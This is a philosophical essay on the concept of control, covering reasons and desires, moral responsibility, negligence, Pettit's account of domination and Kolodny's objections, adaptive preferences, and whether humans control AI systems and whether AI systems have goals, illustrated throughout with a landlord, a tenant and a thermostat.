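- A person has a reason to do something only if it serves one of the person's desires.
- If an act is wrong, there is a reason not to do it.
- Some acts are wrong whatever the person doing them wants.

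Gilbert Harman gave up the third claim in favour of a form of moral relativism, and J. L. Mackie gave it up because he thought all moral claims were false. In 1972, Philippa Foot gave up the second. On her view, the poisoning can be wrong even though the poisoner has no reason to stop. Many philosophers prefer to give up the first.

Michael Smith tries to keep a link between reasons and desires without this result. He thinks that if people had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires, they would all want the same things. The poisoner would then have a reason to stop, whatever he wants now, because he would want to stop under those conditions. Richard Joyce replies that the desires people end up with depend on the ones they started with. Smith's move resembles the move from actual to possible goals in accounts of control, but it requires everyone's desires to converge,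 while those accounts allow possible goals to conflict.

### Deciding to have a goal

Theories of control often treat goals as intentions or plans, as Shepherd's does, and people can adopt these at will. This makes it harder to believe that having a goal is enough for having a reason. If it were, the poisoner could give himself a reason to kill his aunt just by deciding to. Michael Bratman raised this objection, known as the bootstrapping objection, in 1987. Broome agrees, observing that an end may be "pointless, stupid or harmful" and that adopting it doesn't change this.

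The objection is weaker against someone who says that reasons come from desires in the ordinary sense. Bradley can't decide to love dancing, so he can't give himself a reason to go to the party that way. But the ease of acquiring a goal is only part of the objection. A poisoner who had always hated his aunt, without ever choosing to, would be just as big a problem for the theory.

Philosophers still disagree about the bootstrapping objection. In *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Brunero lists Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard among those who think intending an end provides a reason to take the means. Scanlon and Ruth Chang think it does so only as a tie-breaker, when a person has sufficient reason for each of several options. On their view, if a landlord would be equally justified in choosing 19 or 20 °C, deciding on 19 might give the landlord a reason to set the dial there. Brunero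 offers a new version of the objection against both views. In *The Bootstrapping Objection*, Piller (2013) argues that all versions fail.

Still, goals seem to put some kind of pressure on the people who have them. A poisoner who fully intends to kill his aunt, knows that he must buy more arsenic to do it and doesn't intend to buy any is being irrational. Broome's explanation depends on exactly what rationality requires. It requires you to intend the means if you intend the end and believe the means to be necessary. Suppose we also have a reason to do what rationality requires. It is then tempting to argue as follows:

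1. You have a reason (to take the means if you intend the end).
2. You intend the end.
3. So you have a reason to take the means.

Broome thinks that the inference is invalid. The brackets indicate that the reason in the first line is a reason to satisfy the whole conditional. He compares the inference with a fallacy about necessity, which the flat can illustrate. Necessarily, if the flat is at 19 °C, it is warmer than 18 °C. The flat is at 19 °C. It doesn't follow that the flat is necessarily warmer than 18 °C, since the landlord could have left the heating off.

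The poisoner can satisfy the conditional either by buying the arsenic or by giving up the plan. Broome is answering Joseph Raz, who had argued that a reason to do one of two things gives you a reason to do each. Broome's counterexample is a person who has a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. She could prevent the hunger by eating lunch or by killing herself, but she has a reason to eat lunch and none to kill herself. Similarly, the poisoner may have a reason to give up his plan and none to buy the arsenic.

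Broome says he is agnostic about whether we have a reason to be rational on every occasion. Raz thinks we have reason to be rational agents in general, because of the good that rational agents can achieve, but may have no reason to meet a particular requirement on a particular day. On either view, a controller with a goal is under pressure to make its plans fit together. This pressure is more than a standard of success but less than a reason to do what the goal requires.

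### Ends that an agent doesn't choose

A reason can depend on facts about a person without depending on what the person wants. A separate article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* series gives biological needs as an example. If the tenant's lungs need warm air, she may have a reason to keep warm even if she doesn't care about her lungs. The landlord, whose lungs are fine, doesn't have that reason. This difference between them doesn't show that her reason comes from a desire.

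This suggests that the standards that apply to controllers could also come from the ends they have because of the kind of thing they are. McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, develops such a view from Aristotle and applies it to robots, sports teams and animals. In this view, an agent has characteristic ends, and the functions of its parts depend on those ends. A robot's ends are the jobs its designers built it to do. A football team's ends come from the rules of football, which is why the whole team scores when one player carries the ball into the end zone. An animal's end is to live well as a member of its species, which involves developing, staying alive and reproducing.

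McAdam imagines a robot in which a faulty mechanism for preventing overheating takes over the motors. By chance, the robot moves just as it would if it were working properly. McAdam denies that the robot is moving itself, because moving the robot isn't that mechanism's job and the mechanism has no direct connection to the robot's sensors. Unlike Winning's light switch, a characteristic end therefore provides a standard that still applies after a part has failed.

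The two views also disagree about the digger wasp, an example of Dennett's that McAdam retells. The wasp paralyses a cricket for her young to eat, drags it to the threshold of her burrow and goes inside to check that all is well. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to check again, however many times this happens. If the only standard is the link between each situation and its response, she is performing perfectly. But by the standard of providing for her young she is failing, because she isn't getting the cricket into the burrow. It seems more natural to say that she is failing, although she may have no idea what the routine is for.

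If we use characteristic ends to decide what an agent controls, we include too much. McAdam calls this the digestion problem. The movements of an animal's stomach serve its good just as the movements of its legs do, yet the animal doesn't digest its food in the way that it walks across a room. McAdam responds by restricting self-movement to behaviour, roughly the observable things an animal does as it goes about its life. The restriction seems right, but it doesn't follow from the idea of an end.

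McAdam holds that goals are themselves subject to a standard, because the function of desire is to track an agent's good and move the agent towards it. A desire that leads away from the agent's good is malfunctioning, much like a robot's faulty cooling mechanism. This reverses the Humean order of explanation, on which desires come first and cannot be mistaken, except perhaps through ignorance or bad reasoning.

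It is less clear that characteristic ends provide reasons. McAdam uses them to explain how a part's movements can count as the whole agent's, and they can do that without providing reasons. If an engineer built a robot to poison people, its parts would have functions and could malfunction, but nobody would have a reason to repair it. Meeting the standard is usually good for living things, which makes it more plausible that their ends provide reasons. But reproduction is part of the human life cycle, and a woman who doesn't want children isn't ignoring a reason to have them merely because her species reproduces.

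### Why care about being an agent?

Constitutivists hope to do better by finding standards that apply to anything that acts. Korsgaard, for example, argues that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, so anyone who acts is already subject to the standards for doing this well. If some standard of control were part of what it is to be an agent, the poisoner couldn't escape it by having unusual desires.

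Enoch (2006) argues in *Agency, shmagency* that constitutive standards give us reasons only if there is some further source of reasons to follow them. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever feature the constitutivist says is essential to agency. If we tell the shmagent that it isn't really acting, it can agree and carry on. Similarly, if a chess player moves a rook diagonally, we can tell her that she has stopped playing chess, but this gives her a reason to move it back only if she has a reason to play chess.

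One reply is that agency is inescapable in a way that chess isn't, since even deciding to stop being an agent would be an action. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. This has some plausibility, since a person born in France may be bound by French law without having had any reason to be born there. But we still need to know why agency would give such reasons when chess doesn't. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of the constitutive norm comes from, and that Enoch's objection therefore looks more powerful than it is.

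Even if one of these replies succeeds, it won't help much with control over particular things. The poisoner may be unable to stop being an agent, but he can stop controlling his aunt's intake of arsenic whenever he likes. The standard by which tomorrow's dose is correct would then no longer apply to him, just as the standards of chess no longer apply to someone who has stopped playing.

### Who answers for the result

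The aunt's family can blame the poisoner without first settling what his reasons were but, on a widely held view, only if he was in control. Winning notes that John Martin Fischer's theory of moral responsibility centres on a notion called guidance control. Fischer and Mark Ravizza set it out in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. A person has guidance control over an action when the process that produces it is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Through such a process, the person must be able to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern that includes some moral ones. There must also be at least one possible situation in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise and, through the same process, does otherwise for that reason.

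Fischer and Ravizza illustrate the idea with a learner driver called Sally, whose instructor has a second set of controls. Sally steers right, and the instructor does nothing. If she had tried to go left, he would have taken over and turned the car right. The car would have gone right whatever she wanted, so she fails Goldman's test for power over its direction. She still guided the car, and she is answerable for how she did it.

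The definition doesn't refer to what Sally wants. To find out whether the poisoner has guidance control, we vary his reasons and see whether he would respond. He would presumably put the arsenic away if a policeman were there. He also understands that people object to being killed, although this doesn't deter him. He therefore has guidance control, and his aunt's family can hold him responsible.

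A person can have a goal and pursue it skilfully without having guidance control. McAdam discusses the unwilling addict, a standard figure in the philosophy of action, who takes a drug out of a desire she wishes she didn't have. He points out that taking the drug is still something she does, since the desire doesn't move her limbs for her. She may be very good at finding the drug and preparing a dose. But if no reason would have stopped her, she lacks guidance control. Few real addicts are like this, because the second part of the condition requires only that one sufficiently powerful incentive would have stopped them.

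Guidance control depends on reasons, so someone who holds the Humean theory that reasons come from desires could say that it also depends on goals. But Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible person to recognise moral reasons, and on the Humean theory a poisoner has no such reason to spare his aunt if sparing her would serve none of his desires. Their account fits better with the view that her life gives him a reason to stop whether or not he cares about it.

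Negligence is even less connected to an agent's goals. Suppose the landlord forgets to have the boiler serviced, and a carbon monoxide leak makes the tenant ill. The sniper knows that his shot will alert the enemy, but the landlord neither aimed at the leak nor foresaw it. The tenant can still blame him, because he should have taken more care.

How much care he owed doesn't depend on what he wanted. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for this in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. An owner is negligent if

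B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking precautions, P is the probability of the accident without them and L is the size of the loss. If a service costs £90 and would prevent a 1 in 2,000 chance of a leak that does £1,000,000 worth of harm, then P × L is £500, and the landlord should have paid for the service. B is what the service costs him, and hating to spend money doesn't make it any larger. A mean landlord owes his tenants as much care as a generous one.

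A defender of goals can reply that goals determine what a person controls, while other norms determine what he owes. The landlord controlled whether the boiler was serviced, because he could have arranged it if he had set out to. The duty of care explains why he should have. We need both control and duty to explain which complaints are fair. The tenant can't blame him for the cold weather, because he doesn't control it. She also can't blame him for painting his own kitchen green, because he has no duty to her to avoid it, even though he controls it.

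This is a sensible division, but it gives goals only a small part in responsibility. As with the boiler that wakes the neighbour, the relevant goal is one the landlord could have had. That goal helps to identify what he controlled but contributes nothing to the norm he broke.

Forgetting makes even the small part doubtful. Perhaps the landlord did have the goal of getting the boiler serviced, and meant to ring the engineer all autumn but kept forgetting. He couldn't have remembered by deciding to, since deciding to remember something already requires having it in mind. One solution is to trace the fault back to an earlier time, as Fischer and Ravizza do with drunk drivers, who may have little guidance control when they crash but had it when they were drinking. Similarly, the landlord could have put a reminder in his calendar in September.

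Tracing works only if there was an earlier moment when he should have seen the need for a precaution. If he has an excellent memory and had never forgotten a service before, there may have been no such moment. The tenant must then either excuse him or hold that people can be to blame for lapses they never controlled. She may still be entitled to compensation, because the law sometimes makes people pay for damage without proof of fault. Someone who keeps a tiger may have to pay for what it does after escaping, however well he built the cage and however much he wanted the tiger to stay inside.

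## Control over people and over what they want

When the target of control is a person rather than a boiler, her goals matter as well as the controller's, and she may object to the arrangement even if it does her no harm. Suppose the landlord swaps the lock for a thermostat that only he can set, from his phone. He likes the tenant and turns it up to 22 °C whenever she asks, though neither the lease nor the law obliges him to. She now gets the temperature she wants on 95 days in 100, as often as someone with a working dial, yet many people would feel that she is still at his mercy.

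### Influence, direction and domination

The political philosopher Philip Pettit includes a goal in his definition of control, but his account of domination doesn't depend on the goals the dominating person actually has. In *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2013) holds that people control their government only if they influence it and their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable, or at least acceptable to those prepared to live on equal terms. He uses traffic to illustrate the difference between influence and control. A man who stands in a busy junction waving his arms influences the cars but produces only chaos. A police officer who waves her arms gives the traffic a pattern, so she controls it. A fallen tree that forces the cars into one lane also gives them a pattern, so presumably control also requires that somebody wants the pattern.

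Pettit also requires that the people's influence be "unconditioned", meaning it doesn't depend on someone else's willingness to go along with it. The tenant's influence over the heating fails this test because it lasts only while the landlord is in a good mood.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination in terms of interference. An agent interferes with someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example, by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates the person in that choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will. His example is an employer who could sack people for their political remarks but lets them say what they like at election time. The employees speak freely, but only with the employer's permission. Pettit takes the idea from the Romans,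 who regarded a slave as unfree no matter how much the master allowed.

He thinks such a power wrongs the person under it only if it threatens the basic liberties, which are the choices that people in a given society need in order to flourish, such as where to live and whom to associate with. These liberties are adequately protected if people can look one another in the eye without having good reason to feel fear or show deference because of the other's power to interfere. A landlord's power to lower the living room temperature by two degrees probably passes this test, but the power to turn off the heating in January, when the landlord knows that the tenant has nowhere else to go, probably doesn't.

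So the tenant's complaint doesn't depend on what the landlord wants. He may wish her well or never think about her. In Shepherd's terms, he has control over whether she freezes without exercising it, and having it is enough for the complaint. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, applies the same reasoning to states. A government can't justify its power over its citizens merely by providing benefits or employing virtuous officials, because it may still be imposing an independent will on them. Pettit asks instead that citizens share equally in controlling the government.

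The landlord's power consists in what he could do if he wanted to, so goals still have a place in this account, and it is close to the possible-goal accounts of control. The tenant's goals also matter a little, because Pettit counts two ways of doing something as separate options only if the difference matters to the person choosing or by convention. Writing to a newspaper by post or by email would normally count as one option. But the tenant doesn't have to mind the landlord's power, or even know about it, for it to make her less free. If she discovers years later that he could have cut off her heating, she will conclude that she was less free than she thought.

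The landlord, by contrast, has to know that the app has an off switch. If he has never noticed it, Pettit would say he has the material means to interfere but not yet the power.

Some theorists define the unconstrained part of domination differently from Pettit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some call dominating power arbitrary or discretionary, while others describe it as unlimited by the interests of the people under it. Under the second description, the kind landlord might not dominate his tenants, if his kindness counts as a limit on his power. Under Pettit's definition he still would, because he can stop being kind whenever he likes.

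### Is everybody dominated by everybody?

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, attacked this account in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*. One of his objections is that it bases people's complaints on mere possibilities. If the landlord never turns off the heating, the tenant's complaint seems to be that he treats her badly in some other possible world. Kolodny thinks complaints should be about what actually happens.

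He also argues that if mere possibility is enough, nobody can escape domination. Any hundred strangers could overpower the tenant if they all decided to. Pettit accepts that groups, like individuals, can dominate people, so the strangers would dominate her, as would any other large enough group. Laws wouldn't help, because any body strong enough to restrain the state could itself turn on her. The philosopher Thomas Simpson had made a similar argument in 2017.

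Pettit replies that Kolodny has conflated two kinds of possibility. It is possible *for* the landlord to turn off the heating this evening, whereas it is merely possible *that* a crueller landlord will one day buy the building. The tenant should worry about each in proportion to its likelihood, but only the first involves a power that somebody already has over her, and that power is a fact about the actual world. Pettit can still take probabilities into account, and he and Frank Lovett say in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that institutions should maximise the probability that people aren't dominated.

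On this view, the strangers don't dominate the tenant, because they don't form an agent that could interfere with her. Even if each would happily join in, none knows that the others would. Pettit contrasts them with the hostile racists in a café that someone has just entered. If the customers each know that the others would back them up in taunting the newcomer or ordering him out, the group dominates him even before anyone speaks.

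Pettit responds to the worry about restraining the state by distinguishing groups that can make plans from groups that can only carry out the plans they have. A town council can work out what to do about almost any danger to the public, while the lifeguards it hires have ready responses to a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a current. A people restraining its government through elections, courts and protests is more like the lifeguards. Pettit borrows Lovett's example of drivers, who jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but can't jointly attack cyclists, because they have no plan for it. Kolodny had suggested that the people could persecute someone simply by ceasing to restrain the state. Pettit answers that having a plan for restraining it doesn't give them a plan for stopping.

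A possible goal counts in judging an agent's control only if the agent could come to have it. A landlord can devise a plan for almost anything he comes to want, so we may ask what he could do under a wide range of goals. We can't do the same with motorists as a group, because they have no way to jointly adopt most of the goals we might imagine for them.

The reply works well for strangers and less well for people who are nearly organised. Suppose the tenant's five neighbours all want her gone, and each would help to drive her out if somebody else suggested it. One text message would turn a possibility *that* into a possibility *for*. Kolodny points out that such facts tend to come to light. Pettit agrees, but says that this only makes domination likely. That distinction would be little comfort to the tenant, so it seems better to admit that domination comes in degrees, depending on how much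 would have to happen before somebody could act. This still answers the charge that everybody dominates everybody, because a great deal would have to happen before most sets of a hundred strangers could act together.

### Power or inferiority?

Kolodny's rival explanation is that slavery and caste are wrong because they set one person beneath another. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) calls concerns about domination an "unstable amalgam" of a concern with protection from invasion and a concern with social hierarchy. He imagines a society without taxis in which drivers often give lifts to white hitchhikers and never to black ones. A driver who goes past doesn't interfere with anybody's choice, yet white people in that society have a plainly objectionable advantage over black people.

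The example shows that a power to interfere isn't the only thing wrong with hierarchies, but it doesn't show that such a power is harmless where there is no hierarchy. If the tenant were an eminent surgeon and the landlord a retired cleaner whom nobody looks up to, she could still reasonably resent his being able to leave her in the cold. Kolodny could reply that the landlord is her superior within this one relationship. He could add that her complaint is mild because she can afford to move, and Pettit could agree that it is mild. Kolodny allows that what he calls tempering factors, such as an easy way out or a narrow scope, weaken complaints of this kind.

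Pettit and Kolodny disagree more sharply about kind people with power. As Pettit reads him, Kolodny thinks that one person's greater power makes another inferior only if the stronger person uses or welcomes it, or the weaker person submits to it, for example by feeling anxious about it or grateful that it goes unused. Pettit tests this on Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give the husband power over the wife. If Torvald were entirely well disposed to Nora and regretted having the power, Kolodny's complaint would disappear even if the law stayed the same. Nora could also remove the complaint by refusing to submit, so she might be partly to blame if it persisted.

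If Pettit reads Kolodny fairly, Kolodny thinks the strength of the complaint depends on what the people involved want and feel, while Pettit thinks it doesn't. Pettit's view fits this example better. Even if Nora defied her husband Torvald every day, she would still need his signature, and he could regret his power and still use it later. But Kolodny is surely right that it would be worse if Torvald welcomed his power.

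### Learning to like the cold

In another version of the case, the original lock is back in place, and after two winters at 19 °C the tenant no longer wants 22 °C. She has grown used to wearing jumpers and finds her friends' flats stuffy. If control is getting what one wants, she has gained control of the heating without doing anything to it.

Isaiah Berlin noticed the same problem about freedom. If being free means that nobody obstructs what you want to do, a master can free his slaves by training them to want only what he allows. Philosophers call this the problem of the contented slave. In a 1958 lecture, Berlin came close to defining freedom this way, although he also compared giving up one's desires to cutting off a wounded leg to be rid of the pain. He corrected himself in 1969, saying that a person's freedom depends on which doors are open, not on which ones the person wants to go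 through.

In 2011 Pettit argued that Berlin couldn't stop there. His argument, in outline, is:

1. You can't make yourself free merely by adapting your wishes to the options you have.
2. So freedom requires that options you don't want be open too.
3. You also can't make yourself free merely by ingratiating yourself with whoever decides which options you have.
4. So freedom requires that your options not depend on anybody's goodwill.

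Berlin accepts the first two steps. He should reject the third, because a prisoner who flatters the doorkeeper until the door opens does have one more open door. Pettit thinks this is as absurd as the case of the contented slave, and that anyone persuaded by the first step should also accept the third.

The two cases differ somewhat, because a prisoner who learns to love his cell changes nothing outside his own head, while one who wins over the doorkeeper can leave. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have suggested how someone who thinks of freedom as open doors can still explain what is wrong with flattery. The flatterer has lost combinations of options. The tenant can have 22 °C or tell her landlord what she thinks of him, but not both. Pettit can respond by imagining a landlord so amiable that no insult would change his behaviour. Carter and Kramer would say that this landlord's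 tenant loses nothing, and it is no longer obvious that they are wrong.

The argument from adaptation applies directly to control, since a tenant who learns to like 19 °C has only what Barry would call luck. The argument from ingratiation applies less easily. In *A new control problem*, Nyholm (2022) counts telling a willing chauffeur where to go as an indirect way of controlling a car. By the same reasoning, a tenant who can reliably charm her landlord into setting the heating to 22 °C has indirect control over the temperature, though she doesn't control whether she keeps that control. She can therefore control the heating and still be unfree by Pettit's standard.

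### Fitting oneself to the world

Some psychologists do count what the tenant did as a kind of control. In 1982, Fred Rothbaum, John Weisz and Samuel Snyder distinguished primary control, in which people bring the world into line with their wishes, from secondary control, in which they bring themselves into line with the world. They were objecting to a common reading of passive, withdrawn or submissive behaviour as a sign that people had given up on control. They thought that such people were often pursuing it in another way, and they described four forms of it:

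- *Predictive*: the tenant learns to expect 19 °C, so the cold never disappoints her.
- *Illusory*: she thinks of herself as a lucky person and leaves the heating to luck.
- *Vicarious*: she identifies with her strict landlord and takes some pride in his strictness.
- *Interpretive*: she finds a meaning in the cold, perhaps that it is making her tougher.

Their subject was perceived control, so they didn't have to show that she controls anything, but sometimes she does. Nyholm points out that people can't just decide to be in a good mood, but they can improve their mood indirectly by putting on jazz, going for a run in a forest or making hot chocolate. If the tenant deliberately trains herself to like 19 °C by lowering her expectations half a degree a week, she controls her own tastes in the same indirect way. She has a goal (to stop being miserable), a method and a good chance of success.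 She controls her own contentment this way, while the landlord still controls the temperature.

If the tenant's liking developed without her trying, she didn't control that either. The political theorist Jon Elster discussed such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach aren't worth having. Vicarious control, which means taking pride in somebody else's power, is the furthest from the ordinary meaning of "control". It may comfort the tenant, but it gives her no more say over the heating or over herself. It also benefits the landlord, since a tenant who admires him won't complain.

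### Three repairs

Someone who defines control as getting what one wants could add a condition to exclude the contented tenant. The condition could be that she would also have been able to get other temperatures if she had wanted them, that nobody implanted her wish for 19 °C, or that she can revise that wish. The table shows whether she controls the temperature under each definition when she wants 19 °C and gets it.

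| | Possible goals count | Wish not implanted | Wish open to revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked dial; she came to like 19 °C unaided and could change back | no | yes | yes |
| Locked dial; the landlord conditioned her and she can't shake it off | no | no | no |
| Working dial; the landlord conditioned her and she can't shake it off | yes | no | no |
| Working dial; the landlord conditioned her but she could shake it off | yes | no | yes |

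The top row shows the contented slave, and only the first repair handles this case. The tenant's wish can be entirely her own, and she can be able to give it up, but neither fact affects the temperature because the dial is locked. If she grew up in a cold farmhouse and has always liked 19 °C, she would count as in control of the temperature under the other two definitions, even though she can't turn the dial.

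The first repair looks weak in the third row. Suppose the landlord removes the lock and instead makes small remarks about gas bills and hardiness for months, until the tenant has a lasting distaste for warm rooms. She could turn the dial to 22 °C, but she never will. The landlord gets his 19 °C as reliably as he did with the lock. An AI system that altered its users' wishes could likewise settle the outcome while leaving all their options open.

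Counting possible goals still gives the right answer about the temperature, because the tenant does control it. The landlord also controls it through her, as a photographer controls a lens by controlling the autofocus. The problem is his control over her wishes, which counting possible goals was never meant to measure.

The condition about implanting is an attempt to measure control over what people want. Alfred Mele's example of Ann and Beth shows its appeal. Ann is a hard-working philosopher who came by her devotion to work in the ordinary way. Beth was more relaxed until her dean had her brainwashed to share Ann's values. The two women now want the same things and act on them in the same way, yet it is natural to say that Ann governs her own life and Beth doesn't. The difference lies entirely in their histories. But other people help shape everyone's wishes. Parents work hard to make their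 children want to be honest and to brush their teeth, and the condition has to allow this while ruling out what the dean did. It would therefore have to specify which methods of influencing people are acceptable, and we would need to judge the methods before we could say who was in control.

If being in control requires the power to revise one's desires, we can judge whether people are in control without searching through their pasts. The requirement also covers people whom nobody has manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a driver who takes every turning freely, but is driving only because an addiction to cigarettes compels a trip to the tobacconist before it shuts. Nobody is blocking the driver, who is still not in control because he or she would rather be rid of the addiction. On this view, Beth may be in control, provided that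 she could judge her new devotion to work excessive and cut back.

But a clever enough manipulator would also shape the standards people use to revise their wishes. If the landlord has taught the tenant that wanting warmth is a weakness, she will approve of her liking for 19 °C however carefully she examines it. Being able to revise her wishes helps only if she can draw on other information and other people. It is hard to say how much of this she needs, and probably no test could guarantee that her verdict was independent of everyone who had ever influenced her.

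The repairs don't really conflict, because they apply to different kinds of control. Counting possible goals is the best way to find out what a person controls, and the tenant with the lock lacks this kind of control. Whether a person controls her own wishes is better judged by whether she can revise them and whether there are some limits on how others may shape that ability. The tenant with the distaste for warm rooms lacks control of this kind.

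### When the thing controlled looks like a person

Writers on artificial intelligence usually treat control as good and the loss of it as dangerous. Nyholm thinks that this depends on who is controlling whom. He describes control as having at least five dimensions:

- whether the thing matches or tracks your values, wishes or instructions;
- how well you understand it;
- whether you can monitor it;
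- whether you can intervene, and how precisely and easily;
- whether you can change it or stop it.

Control can also be more or less robust, depending on the range of circumstances in which it survives, and different people can hold different parts of it. The tenant with the lock and a thermometer can monitor the temperature but not change it. Once she learns to like 19 °C, the room also matches her wishes, and she seems to have gained a second dimension of control. This is a smaller version of the contented slave problem. Nyholm could avoid it by insisting on "tracks", since a room that tracked her wishes would have warmed up when she wanted 22 °C.

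None of the five dimensions determines whether having control is good. Nyholm observes that people admire self-control for its own sake, as part of virtue, autonomy or dignity, and similarly admire a gymnast's control of her body. But they think it is bad in itself for one adult to control another, with slavery as the extreme case. Even harmless control can be excessive, as when someone is called a "control freak". Control can also be unsafe. He cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order, so it stops on a motorway when a passenger tells it to.

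Nyholm infers from this that controlling some AI systems could be a form of self-control, and might be admirable in itself, because they pursue their users' goals so closely that we could think of them as extensions of the users. Someone who lost control of such a system would resemble a driver who had drunk too much. An organisation could show the same virtue or vice, so Nyholm would commend a military unit that keeps its AI systems under control.

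This reasoning goes wrong if we forget about the people being controlled. A police force that uses software to track suspects may be exercising self-control when it controls the software, but it is also controlling the suspects, and its self-control doesn't excuse that. Nyholm himself notes that Kant thought self-control has worth only in someone with a good will. The poisoner in the previous section had excellent self-control, which made him more dangerous to his aunt.

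His other conclusion is about robots that look and behave like people. He argues that complete control over something that represents a person may symbolise complete control over a person. This leads to what he calls a control dilemma, in which giving up control of such a robot might be dangerous and keeping it would be distasteful. He isn't worried about wronging the robots themselves, because he doubts they will ever have minds like ours. He suggests not building humanoid robots without a strong reason, such as the one behind Kaspar, a robot used in experimental therapy for autistic children. He is less troubled by the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro controlling a robotic copy of himself than by Ishiguro controlling Erica, a robot he built to look like a woman.

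The symbolic argument can't rest only on a resemblance to controlling a person. A puppeteer has complete control over a figure made to look like a person, and audiences don't find this sinister. They might if the puppet were a likeness of an audience member and the show consisted of humiliating it. The meaning of a representation of control seems to depend on what the controller does with it and what he appears to want.

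In a 2023 reply, the philosopher Daniela Vacek challenges the premise about people. She first suggests that we stop talking about complete control, since nobody has it over another adult and hardly anybody wants it. A jealous husband may want to decide what his wife wears and whom she meets, but not how often she blinks or how much cereal she eats. Someone who wanted complete control over an AI system would lose most of the benefit of a system that can work things out for itself. People want considerable control, meaning control that is extensive and fairly robust in its context, and Vacek thinks this is enough to raise Nyholm's problem.

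She then argues that considerable control over people is often not wrong. Parents control children, teachers control pupils, employers control employees and the head of a research project controls the members of the team. In many such roles, one person may be responsible for what another does, or may act through them, and doing the job well requires control. A project leader who made no effort to ensure that the work got done would be a bad one. If controlling a person is often acceptable, then representing such control can't be wrong merely because it is control over a person that is represented. Nyholm has to explain why the owner of a humanoid robot is more like the jealous husband than like the project leader.

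Vacek adds that acceptable control stops at the limits of the role. An employer may check an employee's work but not her religion, and a teacher may stop pupils smoking in class but may not choose their friends. This fits well with Pettit's account, but Vacek's limits concern what the employer may do, while Pettit would also ask whether anything stops the employer from going further. An employer who never asks about religion but could sack people over it fails Pettit's test even though he respects Vacek's limit.

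Nyholm could reply that owners have far more control over humanoid robots than employers have over employees. An employee can resign, her employer has to pay her, and the law restricts what he can demand. The owner of a humanoid robot could switch it off, sell it or change what it is built to pursue. "Complete control" is an exaggeration for spouses and staff, but it is much closer to the truth for robots, and being able to rewrite another's goals looks more like mastery than management. That doesn't make it wrong to own such a robot, since by Nyholm's own account it probably isn't a being that can be wronged. But it does make the examples of parents and project leaders a poor guide to what the robot represents.

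## Artificial systems as controllers

An owner may be able to change a machine's goal even if nobody chose the goal it has now. Suppose the landlord replaces the thermostat with a controller that learns. Its manufacturer trains it by rewarding low gas bills and few complaints, and after a winter in the flat it holds the room at 21 °C. It turns the boiler up when the tenant opens a window and down when the sun comes in. The landlord would have chosen 19 °C and the tenant 22 °C, and nobody at the manufacturer had a particular temperature in mind.

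An engineer would readily say that this device controls the temperature. But if control requires a goal, something must have the goal of keeping the room at 21 °C, and none of the people involved does. Perhaps the device has that goal simply because it works to maintain that temperature. Perhaps the goal belongs indirectly to the people who made the device. Or perhaps some machines have goals of their own and others, possibly including this one, don't.

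### The goal in a camera

Gentry gives the example of a photographer at a 100-metre race, who would have to keep refocusing a manual lens as the runners moved. In the type of autofocus Gentry describes, a mirror splits the incoming light into two images whenever the lens is out of focus. A sensor compares the images, and the system uses the difference to calculate how far the lens has to move, then sends the lens a correction signal. The process repeats if the images still don't coincide, and it takes less than a second.

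To count this as control, Gentry slightly broadens Shepherd's 2014 definition, which requires an intention, to also allow a goal or a "derived intention". He requires the machine to guide its behaviour towards the goal, do so in varied circumstances and process information about the thing it controls. A toaster on a timer fails the third requirement, but the autofocus meets all three and may follow a sprinter better than the photographer could.

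Gentry argues that the correction signal is an instruction about how to move the lens, and that it has this meaning because the designers selected it for the job. This answers the possible objection that the signal is only an electrical pulse and isn't about anything. The signal's meaning comes from the designers, but he thinks that is good enough. A stop sign also gets its meaning from people, and it is still an instruction to stop.

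Gentry adds two conditions for a person and a machine to form a single control system. The person must delegate the task to the machine and have reasonable expectations of it. A photographer who expects his camera to shoot fire at his enemies won't control any fire with it. The camera can still control the focus, so its goal doesn't come from whatever its user hopes for.

The case for thin goals like these is convincing if we only want to know whether the engineer is speaking correctly. It fits the old thermostat perfectly, since somebody set it to 19 °C, but it fits the learning controller less well. Gentry traces the meaning of a machine's signals to its designers, and no designer selected 21 °C. He could answer that the designers selected the training and the training selected 21 °C, but then the goal would no longer match anything a designer had in mind.

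### Goals that come from people

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that a machine's goals depend on human ones even when it works without supervision. Her example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health and learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance. When the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the patient to get help. Popa thinks that to fully explain why it errs on that side, we have to know both how it works and that its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. In her view, any goals such a system sets for itself are sub-goals that serve the goals people built into it.

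She contrasts machines with living things, which have goals such as survival and reproduction. Even if scientists made artificial organisms that reproduced, she says, the aims of the research would explain their reproduction. For example, the scientists might have found breeding cheaper than making every generation from scratch. By the same reasoning, 21 °C is a sub-goal, because holding the flat at that temperature keeps bills low and complaints few, as the manufacturer wanted.

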